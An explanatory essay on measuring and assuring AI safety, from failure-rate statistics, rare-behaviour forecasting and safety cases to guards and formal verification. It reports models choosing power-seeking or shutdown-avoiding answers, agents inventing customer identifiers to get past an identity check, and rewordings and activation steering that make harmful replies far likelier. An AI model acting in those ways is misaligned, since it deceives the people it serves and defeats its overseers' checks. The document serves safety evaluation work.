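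Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

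They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input per month needs only 16 days. An AI model that makes one critical decision a month might qualify, but a model that continuously controls a vehicle would not.

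The difficulty of confirming very low failure rates isn't due to the probabilistic nature of AI, because it also arises in programs that involve no chance. Butler and Finelli describe software as either correct or incorrect for each input, and its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Testing a language model at temperature zero has the same limits.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

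#### Repairing what the tests reveal

When a program fails a test, developers usually repair it and test it again. Reliability growth models use the history of failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, its average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing up to that point had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time had risen to 70 times the new average.

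Testing has diminishing returns because common faults show up and get repaired first. Each remaining fault is rarer, so it takes longer to find and repairing it helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six experimental programs to the aviation target and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

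A repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. This matters even more for AI, because retraining a model to remove one failure may change its behaviour on many other requests.

Repeated testing can also mislead a developer who reports only the last result. Suppose her repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at $3/n$. Each round of $n$ tests then has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and over 14 rounds, the chance that at least one shows none is more than half.

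#### Several versions and a vote

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the system follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million.

Butler and Finelli object that this result depends entirely on assuming independence. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

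One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each version's overall failure rate is 0.1%, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. The same problem arises when an operator uses one language model to check another, because the same requests tend to be difficult for both.

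Testing can't rule out rare joint failures. If versions of a system fail together once in ten million hours on average, even a hundred years of testing would probably not show it.

#### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. Littlewood and Strigini also consider what an engineer might know beforehand. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that a program runs for another $t$ hours without failure is

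$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the prior belief. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. This equals one half when $t$ equals $t_0$. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

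If $a$ stays at 1, $b$ has the same effect as that many hours of earlier failure-free testing. Suppose an engineer sets $b$ to a million hours. Before the test, she thinks the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. After 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that figure rises to 1,001,000 hours. Almost all of her confidence comes from what she believed before the test, so she needs a good reason for believing it.

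A development method's past success is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known about the method, the estimated chance that the next one will too is $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that it will not. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Combining a good track record with a test that found no failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. A mathematical proof that the program is correct can add more, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

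Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then became more important, such as the accuracy of the simulation and of the checks on its results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what an engineer can show depends on the system. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

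### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that only counts failures leaves out how likely each query was to cause one. A model may answer two queries safely even though it had a 5% chance of a harmful reply to one and a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful reply to the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

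The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest values follow one of three known patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the highest scores follow the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, its logarithm then falls along a straight line when $\psi$ is high:

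$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They estimate $a$, which is negative, and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. In a set of $n$ queries, the worst should be roughly at the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives this score, and a second formula turns it back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

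Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the factor is two-thirds and the highest probability among 100 queries is $10^{-6}$. The exponent then rises from −6 to −4 at 1,000 queries, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
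| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the trend would have given her reason to expect failures over a larger number of queries.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used small groups of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in larger groups, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful reply or a revealing keyword instead of sampling complete replies.

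Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of group sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

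The average error over all these combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. The simpler method was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose answers that increased its power or avoided a shutdown when instructed to act as various kinds of assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Where no instruction in the small test had raised the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one. These cases matter most because the small test alone would not reveal the risk. All the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it can do more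 than choose between two options.

The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so another small test could give a noticeably different result. Jones and colleagues extended them by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale, but this assumes the line stays straight. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that triggers a separate flaw, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries may not reveal it.

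### Making rare replies common

Estimating an elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues showed how much a few samples can miss by sending five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. The table compares a single reply at temperature zero with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

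| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an older statistical technique for rare events. They alter the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $x$ and $q(x)$ is the altered model's, the estimate from $k$ replies is

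$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge, usually another model, considers the reply harmful, and 0 if not.

Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. It will appear about 200 times in 1,000 samples from the altered model. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the total is about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, which matches the reply's probability in the original model. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful replies.

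The researchers make the altered version by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the average difference to its activity while it writes. They search for the best strength for this change, because harmful replies stay rare if it is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if it is so large that the altered model writes replies the original would hardly ever give. They can also mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

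The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, the brute-force estimates used only 10,000 samples, so they are imprecise. Ten harmful replies in 10,000, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Brute force can't check the method's estimates when they are as low as one in a billion. The method may also underestimate the probability if the original model has a kind of harmful reply that the altered version rarely produces.

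#### Rewording the same request

Angell and colleagues then had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest new one. A developer who has tested one wording of a request therefore knows little about the risk from other wordings.

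The effect of wording is less of a problem if a tester has risk estimates for many queries. If a share $s$ of queries have a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-(1-s)^n$. For example, if one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will be too. The researchers used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every request must have had wordings in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but doesn't show that it works for new kinds of request.

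This technique requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models. The experiments also covered only single replies from models without separate reasoning steps.

### Proven lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues object that such methods give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. They instead calculate a number guaranteed not to exceed the true probability of a harmful reply to one exact prompt.

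All the possible replies form a tree. The first token is a choice among many branches, each of these splits again at the second token, and so on. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a partial reply contains something harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful. An algorithm can search the tree for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. If it finds two separate branches with probabilities of 0.03% and 0.01%, the true probability of a harmful reply is at least 0.04%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

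The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm starts with branches that are fairly probable and where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful replies. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the algorithm finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower, but still correct.

The table shows results for four requests, each with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, a temperature of 1 and a choice among the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was zero for all four requests.

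| Request | Model | Proven lower bound | Upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phi-4 | 0.00000000000003 | 28.4% |
| B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0000004 | 5.2% |
| C | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00000004 | 9.2% |
| D | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00000002 | 11.9% |

For request B, the true probability could be from about one in 2.5 million to one in 19. The upper ends are high because 1,000 tokens allow only a few dozen replies under most settings, and more sampling would lower them.

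A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous. If users sent request B a billion times, the model would give at least 400 harmful replies on average, although a small test would probably have found none. The search also produces examples of these replies, which developers can use in further training. But a lower bound can't show that a model is safe, because a bound close to zero may mean either that harmful replies are extremely rare or that the search missed the branches that contain them.

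To certify safety, a developer needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply. She could prove one by finding harmless branches until the rest of the tree had a total probability below her limit. For a limit of one in a million, those branches would have to make up 99.9999% of the probability. A reply of 128 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a total probability of about one in 2.5 trillion, so she might have to check trillions of replies to a single prompt. The Clopper-Pearson interval also gives an upper bound, but only with 95% confidence, and lowering it takes as many tests as the rule of three implies.

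### Representative queries, a reliable judge and an unchanged model

Every result about future use assumes that the tested queries represent the ones users will send. Suppose three million tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in a million, but the tests left out a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 of those users send. If the model always fails on that kind, its true failure rate is at least 100 times that limit. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts under distribution shift, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The assumption also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

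The judge of harm must also be reliable. If it misses one failure in five at random, a clean test supports a limit of about $3.75/n$, slightly weaker than $3/n$. But if it always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw in a program, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge can't detect. Even the proven lower bounds depend on the judge. In three of the four examples, the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so a refusal containing one of them would count as harmful.

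False alarms become a problem when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 in three million tests. Someone would have to check them all, since a single real failure among them would mean the system had not passed every test.

Finally, the model in use must be the same as the tested model, with the same sampling settings, instructions and tools. A service that replaced its model every month would need three million new tests a month to keep its limit at one in a million, unless it had good evidence that each update hadn't made rare failures more common.

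## Assurance when failure cannot be ruled out

Few developers can run three million tests, and even fewer can show that their tests match real use. Those who cannot may still have good reasons to think that a system is safe enough. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants set out such reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers can make this argument for a system that will sometimes fail, as long as they show that the failures will be rare or mild enough for the stated use.

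### A safety case for a refund agent

A safety case starts with a claim about the system. Engineers support the claim with evidence, such as test results or a proof, and argue why that evidence is enough. The main claim is usually too broad to support directly, so they break it into smaller ones.

Suppose a small online shop receives 100 refund requests a day, and an AI agent reads each one and decides whether to pay. The owner wants to claim that wrong refunds will cost at most £300 a month on average, and never more than £90,000 in a month of 30 days. Her safety case might look like this:

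| Step | Evidence | Does it rest on a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can pay out money only through the payment program | A review of the agent's access rights | No, though the reviewer may have missed a route |
| 2. The payment program refuses any refund above £100 and stops at £3,000 a day | A proof about a short conventional program | No |
| 3. The agent wrongly pays at most 0.1% of requests like those in the test | 3,000 independent test requests without a wrong payment | Yes, a 95% confidence bound |
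| 4. Next month's requests will be like those in the test | A comparison with the past year's requests | Yes, but it is a judgement that nobody can calculate |
| 5. Staff will soon notice if the requests change and the agent starts to fail | A daily check of 20 requests chosen at random | Yes, the chance that the sample includes a failure |

Steps 1 and 2 support the limit of £90,000, because the program pays out at most £3,000 a day for 30 days, even if the agent gets every request wrong. Steps 3 and 4 support the lower figure, because at an error rate of 0.1% the agent makes three wrong payments in 3,000 requests, each costing at most £100.

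The fifth step limits how long an unexpected failure can last. If the agent wrongly pays 20 of a day's 100 requests, a random sample of 20 requests has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If it wrongly pays only one, the chance is 20%. Staff also have to recognise a wrong payment when they check it.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the payment limits don't hold, a 5% chance that the test result is misleading and a 10% chance that next month's requests will differ from those in the test. The chance that at least one of these is true can't exceed their sum, 16%, however they are related. So she can be at least 84% sure of the £300 claim and at least 99% sure of the £90,000 claim. (The 5% is a simplification, because a 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that this particular limit is correct.) Most of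 her doubt about the £300 claim comes from the chance that next month's requests will differ, so more tests of the same kind would help her little.

A safety case covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The table doesn't include the danger that the agent might reveal a customer's address, or that it might refuse money to people who are entitled to it. Engineers search for such dangers through hazard analysis. According to NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, this is very difficult for AI because developers generally don't specify the behaviour they expect and a model's decision-making is opaque.

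### Simple checks around an untrusted model

The owner can be most confident in a claim that does not depend on the language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend designing safety-critical AI systems to support such claims wherever possible. Engineers normally justify confidence in a critical system by understanding almost completely how it works and how it could cause harm. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can analyse fully.

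They contrast this "dependability perspective" with attempts to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see value in both, and in a range of designs in between. But they consider it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is free of faults, so a designer has to catch its errors before they do damage, or limit the damage and recover from it. Recovery doesn't help when the harm is irreversible. In the refund example, the £100 limit catches some errors and the daily limit restricts the damage from the rest.

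*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives automatic emergency braking as an example of a guard. The United States will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. It needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and formulas for how a vehicle moves. Engineers can show that it works under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour, even if they don't understand the neural network that drives the car.

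Such a guard is crude. It may brake hard on a false alarm, or when the car was about to steer round the obstacle, and cause a collision with a car behind. It also does nothing about other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system between the main software and the emergency brake. For example, if the main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety system might treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early. This system also relies on machine learning, so engineers can't fully vouch for it, but it only has to make emergency braking less frequent.

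A more serious difficulty is that many guards rely on information about their surroundings. To check a planned turn, a guard simulates it on a map of nearby cars and pedestrians. Engineers can verify the guard, but a neural network draws the map from camera images. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard will correctly calculate that the road on the map is clear and approve the turn. Similarly, the shop's guard can enforce a £100 limit by comparing two numbers, but it may need another AI model to interpret a photograph to check that a customer sent back a broken kettle.

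Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is partly to give guards simple sensors of their own and to restrict where the system may operate. In the longer term, they would have the car predict what its sensors should detect next and run a slower, more careful check if the measurements differ greatly from the prediction. This could reveal a mistake on the map, but it is still a research proposal.

General-purpose language models are harder to guard because their developers don't know how customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby think a guard for such a model can enforce only very general rules, such as respect for the law. Their claim that language models are "completely unpredictable" because they have no model of the world goes too far, since success and refusal rates on familiar kinds of request are often stable enough to forecast. But their point about guards doesn't depend on that claim, because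 a guard needs a definition of harm that a computer can check, and nobody has one for much of what a chatbot writes.

### Two checks instead of one

Engineers also use redundancy, in which a second component can catch what the first one misses. Suppose the shop runs two checks on every refund, and each fails to stop 1% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

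$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

or one wrong refund in 10,000. But if both checks always miss the same refunds, the second adds nothing and the share stays at 1%. Someone who knows only the two separate rates can't say where between zero and 1% the true figure lies.

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence task. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million test inputs. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of the inputs. Professional programmers might have done better than students, but the experiment shows that working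 separately doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, because people can go wrong on the same difficult cases.

The shop's two checks could both fail for the same reason. If 2% of wrong refunds involve a skilfully forged receipt, and each check independently misses half of these and none of the others, 0.5% of all wrong refunds get past both. This is 50 times the original estimate. A fraudster who learns what a good forgery looks like will also make such forgeries more common.

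In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with one, but they find it difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case, or by how much. By the rule of three, the shop would need to put 30,000 wrong refunds through both checks, with at least one check catching each refund, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of wrong refunds would get past both.

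A designer can make shared mistakes less likely by giving the checks different information. If one check reads the customer's message and the other looks up whether the warehouse scanned a returned parcel, a forged receipt won't affect the second. Two language models that read the same message offer much less protection, even if they come from different companies. If nobody has measured how often the checks fail together, a cautious designer would claim a combined miss rate no lower than the 1% of a single check.

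### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tested. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists what such a proof needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise statement of the property to prove. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes supply all three. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The paper adds that the correctness of such software depends on a fixed and known model of a computer, whereas an AI system often works in an environment that its designer only partly knows.

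#### Rice's theorem

People sometimes argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as "never pays a refund above £100". Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

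Suppose a checker could determine whether any program would ever break the refund limit. An engineer could take any program that makes no payments and add a last line that pays out £1,000. The new program would break the limit exactly when the original one finishes. The engineer could therefore use the checker to find out whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

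Despite the theorem, engineers can still prove things about a particular program. The shop's payment program might need only a few lines to reject large refunds, and it is easy to prove that they work. A checker may also handle many programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also does not strictly apply to a single reply from a language model with fixed parameters and limits on input and reply length. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so somebody could try them all in principle, but in practice there are far too many. An agent with unlimited external memory is closer to the programs Rice had in mind.

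*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Jilk, who writes that there "cannot be a general automated procedure" for verifying that an agent absolutely conforms to fixed rules. Because this rules out only a general procedure, it leaves open whether particular agents can be verified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a related limit for individual cases. Any fixed, sound proof system will leave some of them unproved because they contain more information than it can handle, and extra computing power doesn't help. But neither result shows that every useful design is unprovable, so a developer may still be able to choose an AI system that can be verified. Both limits apply even to fully deterministic programs, so they don't depend on random sampling.

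#### Proofs about actions

One way to get a useful proof is to exclude the neural network from it. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which an agent acts. Each action must have a fixed form, such as a refund with an order number and an amount, and verified software allows or blocks it. The proof holds whatever the model outputs.

Every route by which the agent can affect the outside world must pass through this boundary, which is why the refund case begins with a review of access rights. The proof also leaves out timing, hardware faults and other details of the running computer, so *Containment Verification* recommends isolating the agent as well. The proof can't cover honesty or manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's words mean, so the shop could prove that its agent never pays more than £100 but not that it never misleads a customer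 about her rights.

Someone must also translate the rule into a formal language, and may get it wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and describes this translation as the bottleneck. In one test, GPT-4o translated ordinary descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of the results, 96.1% were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a flawless proof of the wrong rule could still give false assurance.

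#### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme would extend proofs from an agent's actions to their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The resulting guarantee is quantitative and may be a probability.

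The £90,000 limit is a small example. Its specification is a maximum loss, and its world model deliberately assumes the worst, that every request could be fraudulent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that a world model overestimate possible effects where feasible, so that the guarantee still holds when the real effects are smaller.

Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Jilk, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, considers it intractable to link an agent's actions to real outcomes, because nobody has a complete physical model of the world. Supporters reply that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require.

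This reply works for the shop, where a few lines of arithmetic cover everything the specification depends on, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot that advises millions of people. To guarantee that the chatbot's advice won't lead anyone to harm themselves, a verifier would need a model of how people react to what they read. Under worst-case assumptions about every reader, the only chatbot that could be proved safe might be one that never replied. The approach is therefore most promising where harm depends on a few measurable quantities, such as money, voltage or speed.

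#### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues try to reduce the need for a single correct world model. They consider a guard that keeps many competing hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. Before each action, the guard searches for a still-plausible hypothesis under which the action looks dangerous. If the risk under that hypothesis is too high, the guard rejects the action.

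A result from probability theory shows how such a search can give a bound. Let $w_0$ be the probability that the guard gave the true hypothesis at the start, and $w_t$ the probability after $t$ observations. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(w_t > \delta\, w_0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta$$

Evidence can temporarily make the true hypothesis look unlikely, but seldom extremely unlikely. The guard can therefore discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis is never discarded, so the highest risk under any remaining hypothesis is at least as high as the true risk.

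For example, suppose the shop's guard starts with three hypotheses about its customers and gives each a probability of one third. After some months, the figures for a certain type of refund are as follows:

| Hypothesis | Probability now | Chance that the refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all customers are honest | 90% | 0.1% |
| Many customers are careless | 9% | 0.5% |
| A gang is sending forged receipts | 1% | 30% |

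For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the cut-off is 1.7%. The gang hypothesis falls below the cut-off and is excluded, so the bound on the risk is 0.5%. For 99% confidence, the cut-off is 0.33%, the gang hypothesis is included, and the bound rises to 30%. A guard that rejects any payment with a risk above 1% would allow the refund at 95% confidence and block it at 99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between how tight a bound is and how likely it is to hold.

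The bound also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start. If nobody had thought of the gang, the guard could collect evidence for years and never consider it. This requirement is easier to satisfy than the need for one accurate world model, but no easier to confirm. Real surroundings allow an enormous number of hypotheses, and a computer can't update them all exactly. Somebody must also define harm precisely enough to calculate its probability under each hypothesis. For Bengio and colleagues, a guarantee that would apply in every context is a long-term goal.

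### Requirements written as probabilities

An operator who can't prove that an agent never breaks a rule may still be able to limit how often it does. Dantas and colleagues point out that absolute rules suit language models badly, because a model can respond differently to the same request. In their example, an agent must verify a user's identity before it opens her data. The probabilistic version of this rule requires the chance of access without verification to stay below 0.01.

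This is modest enough to test, since by the rule of three the operator needs only 300 independent sessions without a violation.

She can also estimate the risk while the agent is working. A system called ProbGuard collects records of past runs, sorts the agent's situations into a limited number of states, and estimates how often each state leads to each of the others. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that a run will end in an unsafe state. Suppose the shop's agent skips the identity check in 3% of sessions. In 80% of those sessions it asks for identification later, and in the other 20% it pays without identification. The overall risk is 3% × 20%, or 0.6%, which meets the requirement. But once the agent has skipped the check, the risk is 20%, so ProbGuard can alert staff before the agent pays.

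According to the survey, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead in simulated driving, without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. These results come from one study in two settings. ProbGuard's estimates depend on past runs, so they can be inaccurate when the model, the users or the tools change.

Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough, because an agent can look for another way to reach its goal. The survey describes a study of customer-service tasks in τ-bench with two openly available models. The safeguards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When an identity check blocked them, they made up customer identifiers and tried again. A second safeguard could compare each identifier with the shop's records,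 but the result shows that the share of unsafe actions stopped can be a misleading measure of how well a safeguard works.

Some evidence suggests that better safeguards can avoid the problem. While a model is still generating a forbidden action, a system called Agent-C replaces it with a permitted one. In shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, the developers did not report how many tasks were both safe and correct, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

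In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose separate probabilistic requirements for three layers of safeguards. They imagine a care robot that has to visit three rooms, bring water to anyone who needs it, and let residents rest. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and rejects it if the robot would enter a room during rest hours. The second compares the plan with current conditions and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. The third controls how the robot moves.

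Here all three layers have to work, because each deals with a different danger. If each works 99% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work $0.99^3$, or 97.03%, of the time. If the developer knows only that each works 99% of the time overall, she can add up the three failure rates and conclude that all three work at least 97% of the time. The two figures are almost the same, so she loses very little by not assuming independence. With redundant checks, however, the same caution can increase the estimated failure rate a hundredfold.

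The calculation is sound, but it depends on the 99% figures, which have to be estimated. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate them when observations aren't independent and how to keep them valid as conditions change. The evidence for existing tools is also thin. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main findings on a scale borrowed from medicine and gave seven the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software projects can require hundreds.

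### What developers and regulators do now

British nuclear engineers have long worked with numerical targets for how often a reactor's protection system may fail. For AI, NCC Group's report to the nuclear regulator recommends studying the whole system before the AI component. Where people can accept or accommodate the AI's uncertain reliability, it recommends relying on measures around the AI. The report mostly assumes that a model stops learning before installation, because showing that every possible later change is safe would probably be infeasible. It is advice to the regulator, not the regulator's official policy. Bloomfield's firm, Adelard, is part of NCC Group, so the report is not independent support for his approach.

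A nuclear operator who followed this advice would not always need a failure rate for the AI. If a conventional protection system can shut down the reactor whatever the AI does, and the AI can't interfere with it, the old target still applies to the protection system. Engineers can use their existing methods to check that the system meets it.

Developers of the most advanced models have no such backup for many of the harms they worry about. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety practices for training models by reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these practices include stronger isolation, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Developers would also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which to stop. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational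 north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

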